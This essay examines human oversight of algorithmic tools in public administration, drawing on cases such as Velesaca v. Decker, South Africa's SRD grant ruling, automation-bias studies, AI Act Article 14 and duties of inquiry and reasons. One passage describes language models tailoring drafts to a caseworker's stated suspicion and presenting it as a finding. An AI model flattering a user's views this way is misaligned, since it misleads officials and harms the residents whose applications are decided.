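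Hellerstein granted an injunction on 31 March 2020 and ordered the office to return to individual assessments. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Velesaca v. Decker*, in his full opinion of 4 May he relied largely on the figures to find a clear and substantial likelihood that the policy existed. ICE accepted that such a policy would be unlawful, at least without public notice and comment.

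His opinion also discusses the principle from *Accardi* (1954) that agencies must follow their own regulations. In that case, a man facing deportation claimed that the Attorney General had circulated a list of people he wanted deported, although the regulations gave the decision to a board. The Supreme Court held that the board had to use its own judgement. A tool that can recommend only detention resembles that list, except that it covers everyone ICE arrests. The comparison also explains why the challenge could succeed even though federal law bars courts from reviewing individual discretionary decisions on detention. The plaintiffs objected that the office had failed to weigh their cases, rather than that it had weighed them badly.

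The dispute continued after the injunction. ICE withdrew its appeal in October 2020, the plaintiffs asked the court to enforce the order that December, and settlement talks followed in 2021. According to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE's 'No Release Policy' Is Back In Effect* (2025), the plaintiffs' lawyers later claimed that the office had released one person and offered bond to nobody between January 2024 and February 2025. This is one side's account, but most of that period fell before the change of president in January 2025, so if the figures are right, the practice did not depend on one administration.

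### When the law makes the check conclusive

Fettering doctrines limit the policies that officials adopt under a law. They help less if binding rules make a computer check decisive, because the official then has no discretion left to protect. South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant, which the government introduced in May 2020 for adults without sufficient means, came close to this.

In *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (Twala, 2025), the High Court in Pretoria examined how the system assessed grant applicants. People could apply only online. The agency compared their details with government databases, such as tax, student-aid and unemployment-insurance records, and asked their banks how much money they had received. If the bank check and the databases conflicted, the 2022 regulations treated the bank check as definitive. The check counted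 every deposit as income, so anyone whose account received more than R624 in a month lost the grant for that month. Wits University's *Governments shouldn't rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) points out that a deposit can be a loan or money received for someone else.

The important design choices were to measure deposits instead of income and to treat the measurement as conclusive, neither of which required a learning system. Applicants could not correct the measurement on appeal, because the regulations barred the appeal body from considering any evidence that the agency had not received with the application. The £25 limit in the British case, by contrast, was lawful only because the Board remained willing to listen.

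A South African research unit estimated in a 2021 report for the Treasury that outdated records in the databases led to about 35 per cent of eligible claimants, or 4.5 million of 13 million people, being wrongly rejected. The high threshold in the invented city misses a smaller share, 28 per cent. The unit's estimate relies on assumptions about how often people change jobs, but both sides accepted that the databases were unreliable.

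The Treasury argued that a programme of this size needs protection against fraud, that bank records prove income more reliably than any other method, and that a wider appeal could correct mistakes. The government conceded that the appeal rules were too narrow. But appeals are suited to correcting occasional mistakes, and are a poor remedy if the first stage wrongly refuses a third of the people it should accept.

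Judge Twala ruled against the government on 23 January 2025. He defined income as money received regularly from work, business or investments, struck down the provisions for database and bank checks, and ordered the agency to accept applications at its offices and new evidence on appeal. He criticised the regulations both for giving the bank check priority and for leaving officials unfettered discretion to resolve conflicts between the checks. This reasoning is less convincing, because a fixed priority leaves officials little to resolve. His reasoning about what the bank check measured is stronger, because the regulations required applicants to have insufficient means and the check could not establish that.

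He also concluded that the government was using the checks to save money. The government estimated that more than 18.3 million people qualified but had budgeted for about 10.5 million. The Treasury replied that a narrower definition of income would cost up to R60 billion more a year. That is a serious difficulty for a state with heavy debts, but a government that cannot afford to pay everyone can openly lower the income limit or the amount, and voters can then judge the decision. The bank check reduced the number of recipients without the government having to announce whom it had decided to leave out.

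The High Court granted the Treasury and SASSA leave to appeal in March 2025 (Damons 2025, *Treasury and SASSA granted leave to appeal ruling on SRD grant*). The Supreme Court of Appeal in Bloemfontein heard the appeal on 25 August 2026 (Roberts 2026). The government warned that the order could cost up to R139 billion a year (GroundUp, *Judges grill Treasury on SRD grant*), while the judges questioned whether the online system shut out people without phones or digital skills.

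The court reserved its judgment. The government has delayed its plan for a permanent benefit until the court rules, according to allAfrica's *Decision On Basic Income Support Delayed Until Court Ruling On SRD Grant*. An appeal normally suspends an order like Twala's, so the bank check has presumably remained in use for the roughly eight million people who receive the grant and for rejected applicants.

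## What officials do with the system's recommendations

South Africa's regulations left officials little room to correct the result of a bank check, but most systems that make recommendations let officials override them. Whether this helps applicants depends on when officials do it. They may follow the system even when other evidence contradicts it, which psychologists call automation bias. Or they may follow it mainly when it fits what they already believe, which researchers call selective adherence. Officials with automation bias accept the system's mistakes about applicants of every kind, while selective adherence leads them to accept mainly the mistakes that match their prejudices.

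Most of the evidence concerns older tools that produce a score, a category or a place on a map. Researchers know much less about officials who work with language models.

### Experiments with invented cases

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran three survey experiments in the Netherlands to find out which of the two tendencies occurs. Participants saw a prediction of how well teachers would perform and other evidence that contradicted it. Some read that an algorithm had made the prediction, and others that a human expert had. Comparing the two groups helps show whether people defer to algorithms in particular or to any confident advice.

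Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found no sign that the 605 participants in their first experiment followed the algorithm more than the expert. They got the same result in the second experiment, which had 904 participants and also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants followed a prediction of poor performance more readily if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the prediction came from the algorithm or the expert.

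The third experiment tested 1,345 civil servants shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits affair, in which the authorities had also relied on a discriminatory algorithm. The participants again showed no automation bias, and this time they showed no selective adherence either. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but the participants may also have answered more carefully because the subject was in the news, and a survey can't show whether they decide real cases with the same care.

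These results are fairly reassuring for a city that replaces a human adviser with software. They are less reassuring for a city that introduces advice where caseworkers had none, because the experiments compared two kinds of advice and people may follow both too readily. The test material also included the contradictory evidence, whereas a caseworker might have to find the letter about the unused bathtub on page 30 of a file.

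Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, in *'Just like I thought'*, tested police officers on a task closer to their own work. In 2021, contacts in four local Dutch police departments passed an online survey to about 400 officers, and 124 completed at least one of three scenarios: a burglary, a cash-machine robbery and a stabbing. A mock AI system, based on one the Dutch police were developing, predicted how the suspects would flee and recommended one of two places where the officer could help close off the area.

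The researchers had already learned from officers which place they would consider sensible. Cash-machine robbers nearly always flee by motorway in fast cars, so a place near the motorway fitted officers' professional judgement and the alternative did not. The researchers randomly varied which of the two places the system recommended and whether it added a short explanation.

Officers rated their trust in the advice from 1 to 7. Advice that matched their judgement scored 5.26 without an explanation and 5.25 with one. Advice that contradicted it scored 4.73 without an explanation and 4.98 with one. Matching advice had a statistically significant effect on trust, but explanations did not. Officers who trusted a recommendation more were more likely to go to the recommended location.

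Selten and colleagues conclude that officers are prone to confirmation bias rather than automation bias. The data support this only in a weaker form, since even unwelcome advice scored above the middle of the scale. The researchers also left out of their analysis a group that had received no recommendation, so the results don't show how many officers the system persuaded to change their minds. An officer who would have gone to the motorway anyway has not really followed a recommendation to go there. And if the motorway is usually the better choice, it is sensible to distrust the other recommendation.

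Selten's result on explanations should still worry anyone who hopes that a well-explained system will correct biased officials, although the explanations were a sentence or two long and a larger sample might have shown a small effect. Bruijnes, Grimmelikhuijsen and Robeer (2025) argue in *Explainable AI Is No Silver Bullet* that whether an explanation helps someone decide to follow, reject or cross-check advice depends on the person, the task and the organisation.

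### Faulty scores in a child-welfare office

A software fault in Pennsylvania gave researchers a rare chance to study how officials handled wrong scores in real cases. Staff on Allegheny County's child-welfare hotline decide which calls about possible neglect or abuse the county should investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that estimated, for each child in a call, how likely the authorities were to place the child outside the home and how likely someone was to call about the child again. The tool converted these probabilities into scores from 1 to 20 and showed the highest score. If any child's placement score was 18 or more, the worker needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

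*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examines a risk-scoring tool used to screen calls to a child maltreatment hotline. For a time, some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so the tool sometimes displayed incorrect scores. The researchers recalculated the scores and compared them with the workers' decisions. Workers had changed their decisions after the tool was introduced, but they followed it less often when the score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. The study found no significant change in disparities by race or social position.

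One likely reason is that the workers had the caller's account and the county's records on the family, so they could see earlier referrals that the tool had counted as zero. According to *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* (2020), which summarises the study, they drew on their experience and outside information particularly to investigate cases with low scores.

The Allegheny study is the best evidence that officials can catch a system's mistakes, but it covers a kind that is easier to catch. The researchers counted a score as wrong if it differed from the model's correct output, which could itself be wrong about the child. Most of the errors were also small. A worker can find a missing referral, but has no similar way to see that the model gives too much weight to a parent's use of public services. The home-adaptation office resembles Allegheny only if its caseworkers open the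 file. If they read only a summary that omits the resident's letter, they have nothing to compare the summary with.

De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a case from Maryland in which judges received sentencing recommendations that contained human errors. For violent offences, the judges tended to follow recommendations that were mistakenly too low and discount those that were too high. They therefore corrected errors in one direction more than the other, which a count of all overrides would not show.

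### Offices where hardly anyone departs

From 2014, Polish employment offices used a program that sorted unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the help they could get. Caseworkers could change the profile. Putri and Syahrina report in *Automated Decision-Making and the Transformation of Bureaucratic Discretion* that caseworkers did so in fewer than 4 per cent of cases. Poland abolished the system in 2019, after the Constitutional Tribunal objected to its legal basis.

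The Polish figure comes from a review of 21 empirical studies published between 2020 and 2025. Putri and Syahrina conclude that officials lose most discretion in employment services, where classification was already routine, and keep most of it in policing. This comparison rests on little evidence, because only four of the studies concern employment and one concerns policing. Thirteen concern welfare and health, two general administration, and one the courts. The review also covers only open-access articles in English, and six of the studies are from Sweden.

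The individual cases are more useful because they show why officials accept recommendations. In Sweden's employment service, officials formally make the final decision, but the agency strongly restricts departures from the algorithm. In Portugal, staff sometimes accepted the result merely to comply with requirements or justify a decision, and otherwise relied on their own judgement. The Portuguese system was immature and used data from 2009 and 2010, so staff were probably wise to ignore it. A high rate of agreement could therefore result from compulsion in Sweden and indifference in Portugal.

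Officials can also get around a system without overriding it. In one study, some American child-welfare workers changed the scores they entered into an assessment tool so that foster-care payments would rise. The tool then recommended what the workers wanted, so these cases would count as agreement with it. In the same study, 80 per cent of practitioners said the algorithm contradicted their expertise.

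Putri and Syahrina also report a Dutch study of paralegals who prepare cases for judges. The paralegals correctly predicted the judge's decision in 67 per cent of cases without the AI system and 48 per cent with it. Judges are not always right, so this doesn't establish that the paralegals' work became worse, but it suggests that advice may not always improve a competent person's judgement.

### What an override rate hides

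Public bodies that want to show human control often cite how many of the system's recommendations their staff reverse. The number is weak evidence of that control unless readers also know which recommendations staff reverse.

Suppose the city's system makes 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations on whether a resident's impairment is "substantial", and 100 of them are wrong. Officials who want to look independent reverse 100 recommendations at random. On average, 10 of these reversals correct an error and 90 create one, so the total number of errors rises from 100 to 180. The officials may still look independent because their override rate is 10 per cent. The table compares this office with three others that use the same system.

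| What officials do | Reversed | Errors corrected | Errors created | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Reverse at random | 100 | 10 | 90 | 180 |
| Reverse after careful reading | 100 | 70 | 30 | 60 |
| Reverse only clear mistakes | 40 | 36 | 4 | 68 |

If both kinds of error count equally, overrides reduce total errors only when more than half of the overrides are right. When a system is right 90 per cent of the time, random overrides are right 10 per cent of the time, so officials must choose much better than chance to help. This gets harder as the system becomes more accurate.

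A low rate of changes is just as ambiguous. If 100 of 1,000 profiles had been wrong and Polish caseworkers had changed 40 of the 1,000, there could have been as few as 60 errors left, if every change corrected one, or as many as 140, if every change introduced one.

Some errors may also be more serious than others. Suppose officials reverse 100 recommended refusals, of which 40 were wrong. They correct 40 errors and make 60 new ones, so the total number of errors rises by 20. But if the council considers refusing a resident who qualifies three times as bad as paying one who does not, the harm falls, because the 40 corrections count for 120 and the 60 new errors for only 60.

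All of this assumes that each recommendation is either right or wrong. That works for the income condition and, with some effort, for "substantially", but not for the amount, where both €5,200 and €6,500 may be lawful. An official who changes the amount neither corrects nor makes an error unless someone overlooked a relevant fact, used an irrelevant one or treated like cases differently. For discretionary choices like this, counting overrides can't show whether they were good, so the city has to examine the reasons for them.

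### Judges who overrode a bail algorithm

The random office in the table is close to what the economists Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang found among American bail judges. An algorithm recommended whether to release defendants before trial, and judges could override it. Judges' decisions are hard to evaluate because when a judge detains someone, nobody learns whether that person would have missed court or committed an offence if released. The researchers addressed this by comparing judges with different release rates, who see similar defendants because cases are assigned more or less by chance.

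When the judges overrode the algorithm, 90 per cent of them did worse than it would have done, and most did no better than random. The remaining 10 per cent beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. They were more likely to use relevant information that the algorithm lacked and less likely to overreact to striking events.

The percentages don't transfer to a housing office. Bail judges are independent and decide quickly, and the researchers measured them against a prediction of misconduct. A caseworker can visit the resident's flat, ask a colleague and take a week. The ordinance requires her to assess need, which she can partly observe, and then choose an amount. Caseworkers with identical powers to override can probably still differ enormously in how well they use them, which an average for the whole office would not show. Refused applicants probably also present the same problem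 of missing outcomes as detained defendants.

Overrides can also widen inequalities. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe a study of another bail tool in which the racial gap in detention grew after the tool was introduced. Judges in whiter counties followed the tool's recommendations more often, and judges overrode low and moderate risk ratings more often for Black defendants than for white ones.

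### Overrides as a limited supply

An official's override rate also depends on how many overrides her office can allow. Pokharel, Das and Fowler work out when a caseworker with a limited number of overrides should use them. In each round of their model, two households need one place. The default gives it to the more vulnerable household, but the caseworker can use an override to give it to the other one if that household would benefit more.

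Suppose a caseworker has one override left and two rounds to go. Using it in this round would add 3 points of welfare. In the next round, there is an even chance that the system's recommendation will already be best, and otherwise an override would add 8 points on average. Saving the override is worth 4 points on average (half of 8), so she should follow this round's recommendation even though she knows it is inferior. In the model, caseworkers should save their overrides if a few cases bring very large gains, and use them early if the gains are all similar.

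The researchers compared the model with data on homeless services in St. Louis, where caseworkers assign households to emergency shelter or scarcer transitional housing. When people leave a programme and free up places, caseworkers shift their overrides towards that programme. The model would predict this, although staffing could explain some of the patterns over time. The "default" that caseworkers overrode was a rule the researchers had reconstructed from the data, so the findings don't show how people respond to an AI tool, but they do give a reason to interpret override rates carefully. A city's override rate might fall in October because its grant budget is nearly empty, even if the quality of the recommendations and the attention caseworkers pay to them haven't changed.

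### Officials with language models

The studies so far tested scores, profiles or simple recommendations. The asylum pilot at the British Home Office is closer to current practice, but it did not test whether officials notice mistakes in a language model's summaries. The missing experiment would have caseworkers decide real or realistic files using a model's drafts, some of which omit a decisive fact, while an independent panel reads the same files without any draft.

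There are reasons to expect better results from conversational models than from scores. In *AI and the Transformation of Accountability and Discretion in Urban Governance*, Goldsmith and Yang (2025) think that conversation with a model may lead officials to use their discretion more reflectively, because they can question an answer, refine it and discover their own assumptions. They rely on studies in which workers learned the limits of such tools and began checking them. However, their paper is mainly conceptual, and its examples of officials keeping their discretion involve older tools, such as an alert system for irregular public contracts in Valencia and a Danish tool that predicts long-term unemployment.

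Conversation could also make selective adherence worse. A score stays at 78 per cent whatever the caseworker thinks, but language models tend to adapt to the views of the person using them. If she types that the resident's complaints seem exaggerated and asks for a draft, she may get a fluent refusal that presents her suspicion as a finding. The Dutch police officers trusted advice that matched their judgement, and a language model can produce matching advice on request. An office could reduce this risk by having the model write its assessment before the caseworker enters any opinion, and by keeping that version in the file.

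A refusal that quotes the therapist's report and the ordinance is likely to be more persuasive than the short sentence the police officers saw. It is also easier to check, as long as it shows where each quotation comes from.

### What Article 14 of the AI Act demands

The EU has decided to rely on human overseers for high-risk systems, which would probably include one that prepares home grants. Article 14 of the AI Act requires developers to design these systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. Oversight should prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, particularly those that remain after the developer has met the Act's other requirements. Oversight measures must suit the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. The developer builds them into the product or specifies what the public body has to do.

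Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits and notice when it malfunctions. They must be able to interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse it in any particular case, and stop the system. The article also requires that they be able to remain aware of automation bias, especially when a system gives information or recommendations for human decisions. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric features, two qualified people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. Under Article 26, the public body must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them.

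These duties concern what the overseer is able to do, so a city could meet them with a clear manual, a training day and a visible "reject" button, even if nobody had rejected a recommendation for a year. The test for meaningful human involvement under data-protection law is stricter because it requires the reviewer to have actual influence on the result. Article 14 doesn't mention time for review, although the support that Article 26 requires could reasonably include it.

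The article mentions automation bias but not selective adherence, which is the bias Alon-Barkat and Busuioc did find in one of their samples. Training officials to distrust the system might make selective adherence worse, because a caseworker who has learned that people rely too much on computers has a respectable reason to reject recommendations she dislikes. The training should therefore include examples in which the system was right and the official's first impression was wrong.

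### Green's objection and the replies

Ben Green, an American researcher who studies government algorithms, published a critique in 2022 of 41 policies that require human oversight. He argues that the policies rely on the unexamined assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively, and that the evidence suggests they can't. More seriously, he argues that requiring oversight that doesn't work makes flawed systems look acceptable. An agency can justify buying a tool with known defects because an official will check the results, and when harm occurs, the agency and the supplier can blame the official.

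Green would shift the burden to institutions. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one for the decision at all and produce evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve this justification democratically.

One could reply that the evidence is less bleak than he suggests, since the workers in Allegheny did catch faulty scores and a tenth of the bail judges beat the algorithm. These findings weaken the general claim that people cannot oversee such systems, but they are little help to an agency that has not tested its own staff. The Allegheny workers had access to the records behind the score and real freedom to depart from it, and an office without these conditions cannot assume it would get the same results.

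The AI Act does not rely on human oversight alone. Developers must also manage risks, check their data and meet accuracy standards, and Article 14, which requires human oversight, deals largely with the risks that remain. But a developer that knows a human will review each case may accept a higher error rate than it would in an automated system, so together the safeguards may protect people less than the legislator intended.

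Caseworkers listen to applicants and can refuse unjust instructions, which are reasons to keep them regardless of how accurate their decisions are. But these reasons do not justify a supplier's claim that having a caseworker involved makes an unreliable model safe.

A practical difficulty with Green's alternative is that institutions can also approve things without looking at them closely. Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025), in *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations*, interviewed six officials in German agencies. Units for data protection, cybersecurity and accessibility had considerable power, including vetoes, but generally became involved only at particular events, such as a new project or a new kind of data. Only one interviewee reported a body for AI with formal authority. Some project teams reduced their plans before these units could see them. Six interviews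 can't establish how common this is, but a single approval before launch would fit this pattern, and possibly nobody would look again after the model changed.

Green's demand for evidence is still justified despite these replies. An institution can test whether its officials catch errors and publish the results, so meeting the demand doesn't require choosing between officials and institutions. An agency that refuses to run such a test should not be allowed to cite human oversight as a reason its system is safe.

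### Measures that may preserve judgement

**Deciding before seeing the advice.** The caseworker could read the file, record whether the restriction is substantial and what amount she would pay, and only then see the system's proposal. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested similar designs in an online experiment in which 199 people chose healthier ingredients for meals with the help of an AI. Some had to answer before seeing the advice, wait for it or ask for it. These designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did, but participants liked them least. The participants were not officials, and if a housing office imposes an unpopular screen, staff may enter "yes" just to get to the next page.

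Selective adherence raises another doubt, because a caseworker who has committed herself to an answer may defend it, and the system could then no longer correct her prejudices. Still, the procedure gives the city a record of every first answer and every change, so the city can see if caseworkers switch to the system's figure whenever it is lower and never when it is higher. The record would also be direct evidence of how strongly the score influences the city's decisions, which courts now ask about under data-protection law.

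Lower caseloads would give officials more time for each file. An official with forty files in a four-hour afternoon has six minutes for each, too little to read a therapist's report, a letter and a draft decision. De-Arteaga and colleagues review research suggesting that time pressure and complex tasks can increase overreliance. German officials told Schmitz and colleagues that staff outside the digital units often had very heavy workloads and saw supervising imperfect digital tools as another burden.

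No study described here varied officials' caseloads to see whether they caught more errors, so the evidence for this measure is indirect. It also uses up the savings for which most offices buy the system. A city could concentrate the extra time where a missed mistake does the most damage, for instance on proposed refusals and on files with a long letter from the applicant. An official with forty files in an afternoon, ten of them such cases, could then spend 15 minutes on each of the ten and three minutes on each of the rest.

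Many systems require officials to explain a decision only when they depart from the recommendation. In Allegheny, dropping a call with a high placement score required a supervisor's approval, while investigating a call with a low score did not. Such a rule can make sense if one kind of error is more serious than the other. It protects children, but some families face unnecessary investigations as a result. In a grants office, a similar rule would make accepting a recommended refusal the easiest way to finish a file.

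Asking officials for reasons whether they accept or reject a recommendation removes this difference. Research on automation bias also suggests that people rely on machines less blindly when they expect to account for their decisions. But officials quickly start using standard phrases, which a language model can supply. A better requirement is for the caseworker to name one fact from the file that the system's output does not mention and say whether it matters. This is hard to do without reading the file. For the resident with arthritis, the fact might be the letter about the bathtub.

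The city could ask experienced officials to decide a random sample of files again without seeing the recommendation or the first decision. The sample must include refusals. It must also include cases where the caseworker agreed with the system, because errors that both missed appear only in those cases.

Suppose caseworkers accepted 960 of 1,000 recommendations, and auditors found 14 mistakes in a random sample of 200 of those accepted. The estimated error rate is 7 per cent, or about 67 cases in all, but with this sample size the true figure could plausibly lie between about 40 and 110. This is enough to show that caseworkers accepted some wrong recommendations. The estimate is far too rough to rank individual caseworkers, although the bail study suggests that they may differ a great deal. Auditors also disagree with each other, so two of them should read some of the same files. When they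 review the amount of a grant, they should look for facts the caseworker overlooked, not for whether they would have preferred a different amount.

An office can test its staff more directly by planting wrong recommendations among the real ones, much as airport-security managers insert images of weapons into luggage scans. If caseworkers catch only 3 of 20 planted mistakes, the office knows that its review is weak without guessing how often the system errs. The office would have to use old or invented files, or stop each planted case before a letter goes out, and it should tell staff about the tests. Staff who know about them may read more carefully, which would improve decisions but make the results a poor guide to how they worked before.

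## What officials must find out and explain, and how courts check it

A city can learn how often its caseworkers catch wrong recommendations by planting some among the real ones, and administrative law may require it to find out such things before it relies on a system. Under the duty to inquire, a public body must gather the information it needs to decide lawfully before it decides. It usually must also give reasons, so that the person affected and a court can check how it used that information. Both duties developed around human officials, and courts are still working out what the duties require when software has collected the facts, weighed them or written the reasons.

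### The duty to inquire

The leading English case arose in 1976, when the newly elected council of Tameside, near Manchester, dropped its predecessor's plan to replace grammar schools, which select their pupils, with comprehensive schools. Teachers had threatened not to cooperate, so the Secretary of State doubted that the council could select pupils before the school year began, and he ordered it to carry out the old plan. The House of Lords sided with the council. As Huq explains, Lord Diplock considered whether the Secretary of State had asked himself the right question and then taken reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. The right question was whether the difficulties made it unreasonable for the council to go ahead. The Secretary of State had never found out whether the council could select pupils tolerably well without the teachers' help.

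Later courts have kept the duty within narrow limits. In *Plantagenet Alliance* (2014), distant relatives of King Richard III, whose skeleton had been found in Leicester, argued that the Justice Secretary should have consulted more widely on where to rebury him. The High Court rejected the claim and held that the authority itself decides in the first place what to investigate and how far. A court steps in only if no reasonable authority could have thought it had the information it needed, not merely because further inquiries would have been sensible. The missing information must be so central that the decision is irrational without it. The Court of Appeal added in *Balajigari* (2019), an immigration case, that the wider an authority's discretion, the more important it is that the authority has the relevant information. A caseworker who chooses an amount between zero and €8,000 therefore has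 more to find out than one who compares an income with a limit.

EU courts speak of a duty of care. The Technical University of Munich imported a Japanese electron microscope and sought an exemption from customs duty. The exemption was available only if no instrument of equivalent scientific value was made in the Community. The Commission consulted a group of experts and concluded that one was. In *Technische Universität München* (1991), the Court of Justice declared that decision invalid and held that procedural guarantees matter even more where an institution has discretion. The institution must examine all relevant aspects of the case carefully and impartially, hear the person concerned and give adequate reasons.

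The experts' role was formally advisory, but the Commission conceded that it had always followed their opinions because it had no other source of information, so the Court looked at the experts themselves. Nothing showed that they knew the scientific fields in which the university wanted to use the microscope, and the university had been unable to put its case to them. A housing office that always follows its model's score because it has no other information is in much the same position as the Commission. A court applying the 1991 ruling could ask what the model's training data contain about arthritis.

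The EU test is stricter than the English one because the judge asks whether the institution examined the case carefully, rather than whether its inquiries were hopelessly inadequate. German authorities must investigate the facts on their own initiative. Since 2017, those that issue decisions automatically must also consider statements by the applicant that matter in the individual case and that the automatic procedure would miss. The resident's letter about the unused bathtub is one example.

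### Craig and Huq on how strict the courts should be

An official who uses AI may lack facts about the matter she is deciding, as the minister did in *Tameside*, and also about the tool that supplied her other facts. Paul Craig argues in the 2025 edition of his textbook on administrative law that the duty to inquire should be more demanding where AI contributes significantly to a decision. According to Huq, Craig doubts that the ordinary rationality test, which English lawyers call the *Wednesbury* standard after a 1947 case, is enough. Craig suggests more searching review where AI endangers fundamental rights or other important interests.

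Huq would keep the ordinary test. What an authority must know to decide rationally depends on the circumstances, so if it relies heavily on a system's recommendation, the system's suitability and reliability can become central information in the *Plantagenet* sense. The authority would then have to make reasonable inquiries about the system as well as the applicant's file. The extent of those inquiries would depend on the statute and on how much the official relied on the output. On this view, courts can demand more from authorities without lowering the threshold for intervening.

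Craig and Huq would both condemn an office that had never tested its system, but they would probably disagree about one that had tested it badly. Suppose the city runs its model on 50 old files and finds three mistakes. With so few files, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere between 1 and 17 per cent, even though the observed rate of 6 per cent sounds tolerable. Under the ordinary standard, a court might well accept the city's view that it had tested enough, because a reasonable authority could have stopped there. A court that reviewed more searchingly could find the test too small.

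The difference shrinks in the most serious cases, because English judges already examine asylum decisions very closely. Open Rights Group's *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government* (2026), a legal opinion that the campaign group commissioned, argues that the Home Office has a heightened duty of inquiry before it uses its interview summaries and policy search tool. The department would have to measure how often the tools produce inaccurate output, find out whether decisions get worse, test for bias, compare the tools with other ways of saving time, and keep monitoring after launch. The opinion criticises the department for judging the search tool's accuracy by asking officials how confident they were in it. This is one side's legal argument, not a ruling, but it follows quite naturally from the existing asylum cases. Courts have no comparable tradition of reviewing home grant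 decisions strictly, so Craig's doubt about the ordinary standard has more force there.

An English court has already faulted an authority for not examining its software, although on a different legal basis. In *Bridges* (2020), the Court of Appeal considered South Wales Police's use of live facial recognition to look for wanted people in crowds. It held that the force had breached its statutory equality duty because it had never satisfied itself, directly or through independent checks, that the program was free of unacceptable bias by race or sex. The manufacturer had refused to disclose its training data for commercial reasons. The court found the refusal understandable, but the police still had to meet their own duty. No one had proved that the program was biased.

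### What an official needs to know about the system

If inquiry extends to the system, the official who uses its output on the arthritic resident's application would need at least the following information:

- What the system estimates or produces, and how that relates to the ordinance.
- Which documents and data it used for this resident, how old they were, and which ones it could not read.
- How often it makes mistakes, in which direction and for which groups, and whether anyone has measured this on the version now in use.
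- Who chose the threshold or, for a language model, who wrote its instructions, and what these tell it to leave out.

The breakdown of errors by group can matter more than overall accuracy. With the high threshold in the earlier example, the model was right 88 per cent of the time. It refused 750 people, of whom 85 qualified, so about one refusal in nine was wrong. Now suppose that 60 of the 750 have arthritis and that 30 of those qualify. Half the refusals in this group are wrong, against 8 per cent among the other 690 people. An official who knows only the overall figure of 88 per cent will trust a low score for the resident far more than she should. If she also reads the therapist's report and visits the flat, the missing figure does little harm, which supports Huq's idea that the duty should grow with reliance.

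A caseworker cannot produce such figures herself, so her office must produce them and pass them on to her. In a 2005 case about a ban on the herbal remedy kava, the English Court of Appeal refused to treat a minister as knowing everything his civil servants knew. By analogy, a test report in the IT department's files would not help a caseworker who had never heard of it. *AI in local decision making*, written for local authorities by the law firm Browne Jacobson, warns that an authority may struggle to defend a decision if it cannot explain the origin, relevance or quality of key inputs. The *Tameside* duty might even support a challenge to an office that keeps no such records. *Judicial Review of Public Data Gaps* examines the duty as one way to challenge public bodies that fail to collect systemic information.

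An official who understands the AI system must still know what is in the file. Open Rights Group's opinion argues that the person deciding must take relevant facts into account, even if an AI tool has already done so. If a summary drops the letter about the bathtub and the caseworker relies on the summary, the city has failed to consider the letter, even though its software processed all of it.

### Reasons for a discretionary choice

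Under German law, the reasons for a discretionary decision should show the considerations on which the authority based it. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights obliges EU bodies to give reasons. English law has no general duty to give reasons but imposes one in many situations. If the city refuses to fund the resident's shower, she should at least be able to work out from the letter whether the city accepts that she is substantially restricted, why it pays nothing rather than €3,000, and how it assessed her own account.

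An official cannot answer any of these questions from a score. A score of 34 per cent only summarises past practice on similar files, so it gives no reason for or against paying her. Galetta and Hofmann, in *Evolving AI-based Automation* (2023), point out that such systems calculate results from past correlations and do not necessarily include a justification for a particular decision. They want public bodies to give detailed reasons, especially about the information and data they used, because nobody can review a decision without those reasons. They also describe a "trompe-l'oeil effect", named after paintings that create an illusion of depth, in which a human can seem to make the final decision although automated steps have largely determined it.

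Covilla is more lenient. He thinks a correlation can itself serve as a kind of reason if the authority explains it properly, at least where no individual right is at stake, as when a health authority selects a fruit vendor for inspection. "We inspect shops with three earlier complaints" is indeed a good reason. But refusing a grant denies a person something she has argued she needs, and the authority cannot answer her argument by pointing to past approvals.

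German law lets an authority omit the reasons for a decision that is automated or one of a large number of similar decisions, if the individual case does not call for them. A tax notice that follows the taxpayer's own return may need none, but a discretionary refusal will usually need some.

According to Ponce Solé, an official's reasons must state what effect the system had on the decision and why she accepted or rejected its proposal. In Ponce Solé's view, it would not be enough to write that the decision is "in accordance with" the proposal, and empty stock phrases should count as no reasons. Spain's non-binding Charter of Digital Rights gives people a right to understandable reasons for digital decisions, which must identify the technology used and explain how the authority applied the rules to the case. It also gives them a right to an explanation when a decision departs from the system's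 proposal. A resident whom the system has wrongly refused could rely on the right to reasons, although the Charter does not expressly require the official to say why she followed the proposal.

Generated text is harder to assess than a score because it already looks like a statement of reasons. Covilla notes that a model words a draft using patterns and predictions, which are not the rationale for the decision. Whether the text gives the real reasons depends largely on the order of events. If the caseworker decides, notes her considerations and has a model turn the notes into a letter, the letter can still state her reasons. If the model proposes a refusal with reasons, and she checks each reason against the file before adopting it, the reasons arguably become hers, as when a head of department signs a junior's draft. But if a score below the threshold triggered the refusal and a model then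 composed a justification from the file, the letter does not state the actual reason for the refusal, even if it sounds sensible.

Courts were wary of reasons given after a decision long before AI. In *Ermakov* (1995), Westminster council had refused housing to a family for reasons set out in its letter, and an officer later told the court that he had really acted for a different reason. The Court of Appeal did not let the council replace the reasons in the letter. German courts allow an authority to add to its reasons for a discretionary decision during a lawsuit, but generally not to give them for the first time. In *Chenery* (1943), the US Supreme Court held that an agency's action must be judged by the grounds the agency relied on when it acted. These rules matter more now that an office can use AI to generate ten plausible justifications within a minute of receiving an objection. A dated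 record of the reasons, made at the time of the decision, is the best protection against justifications invented later.

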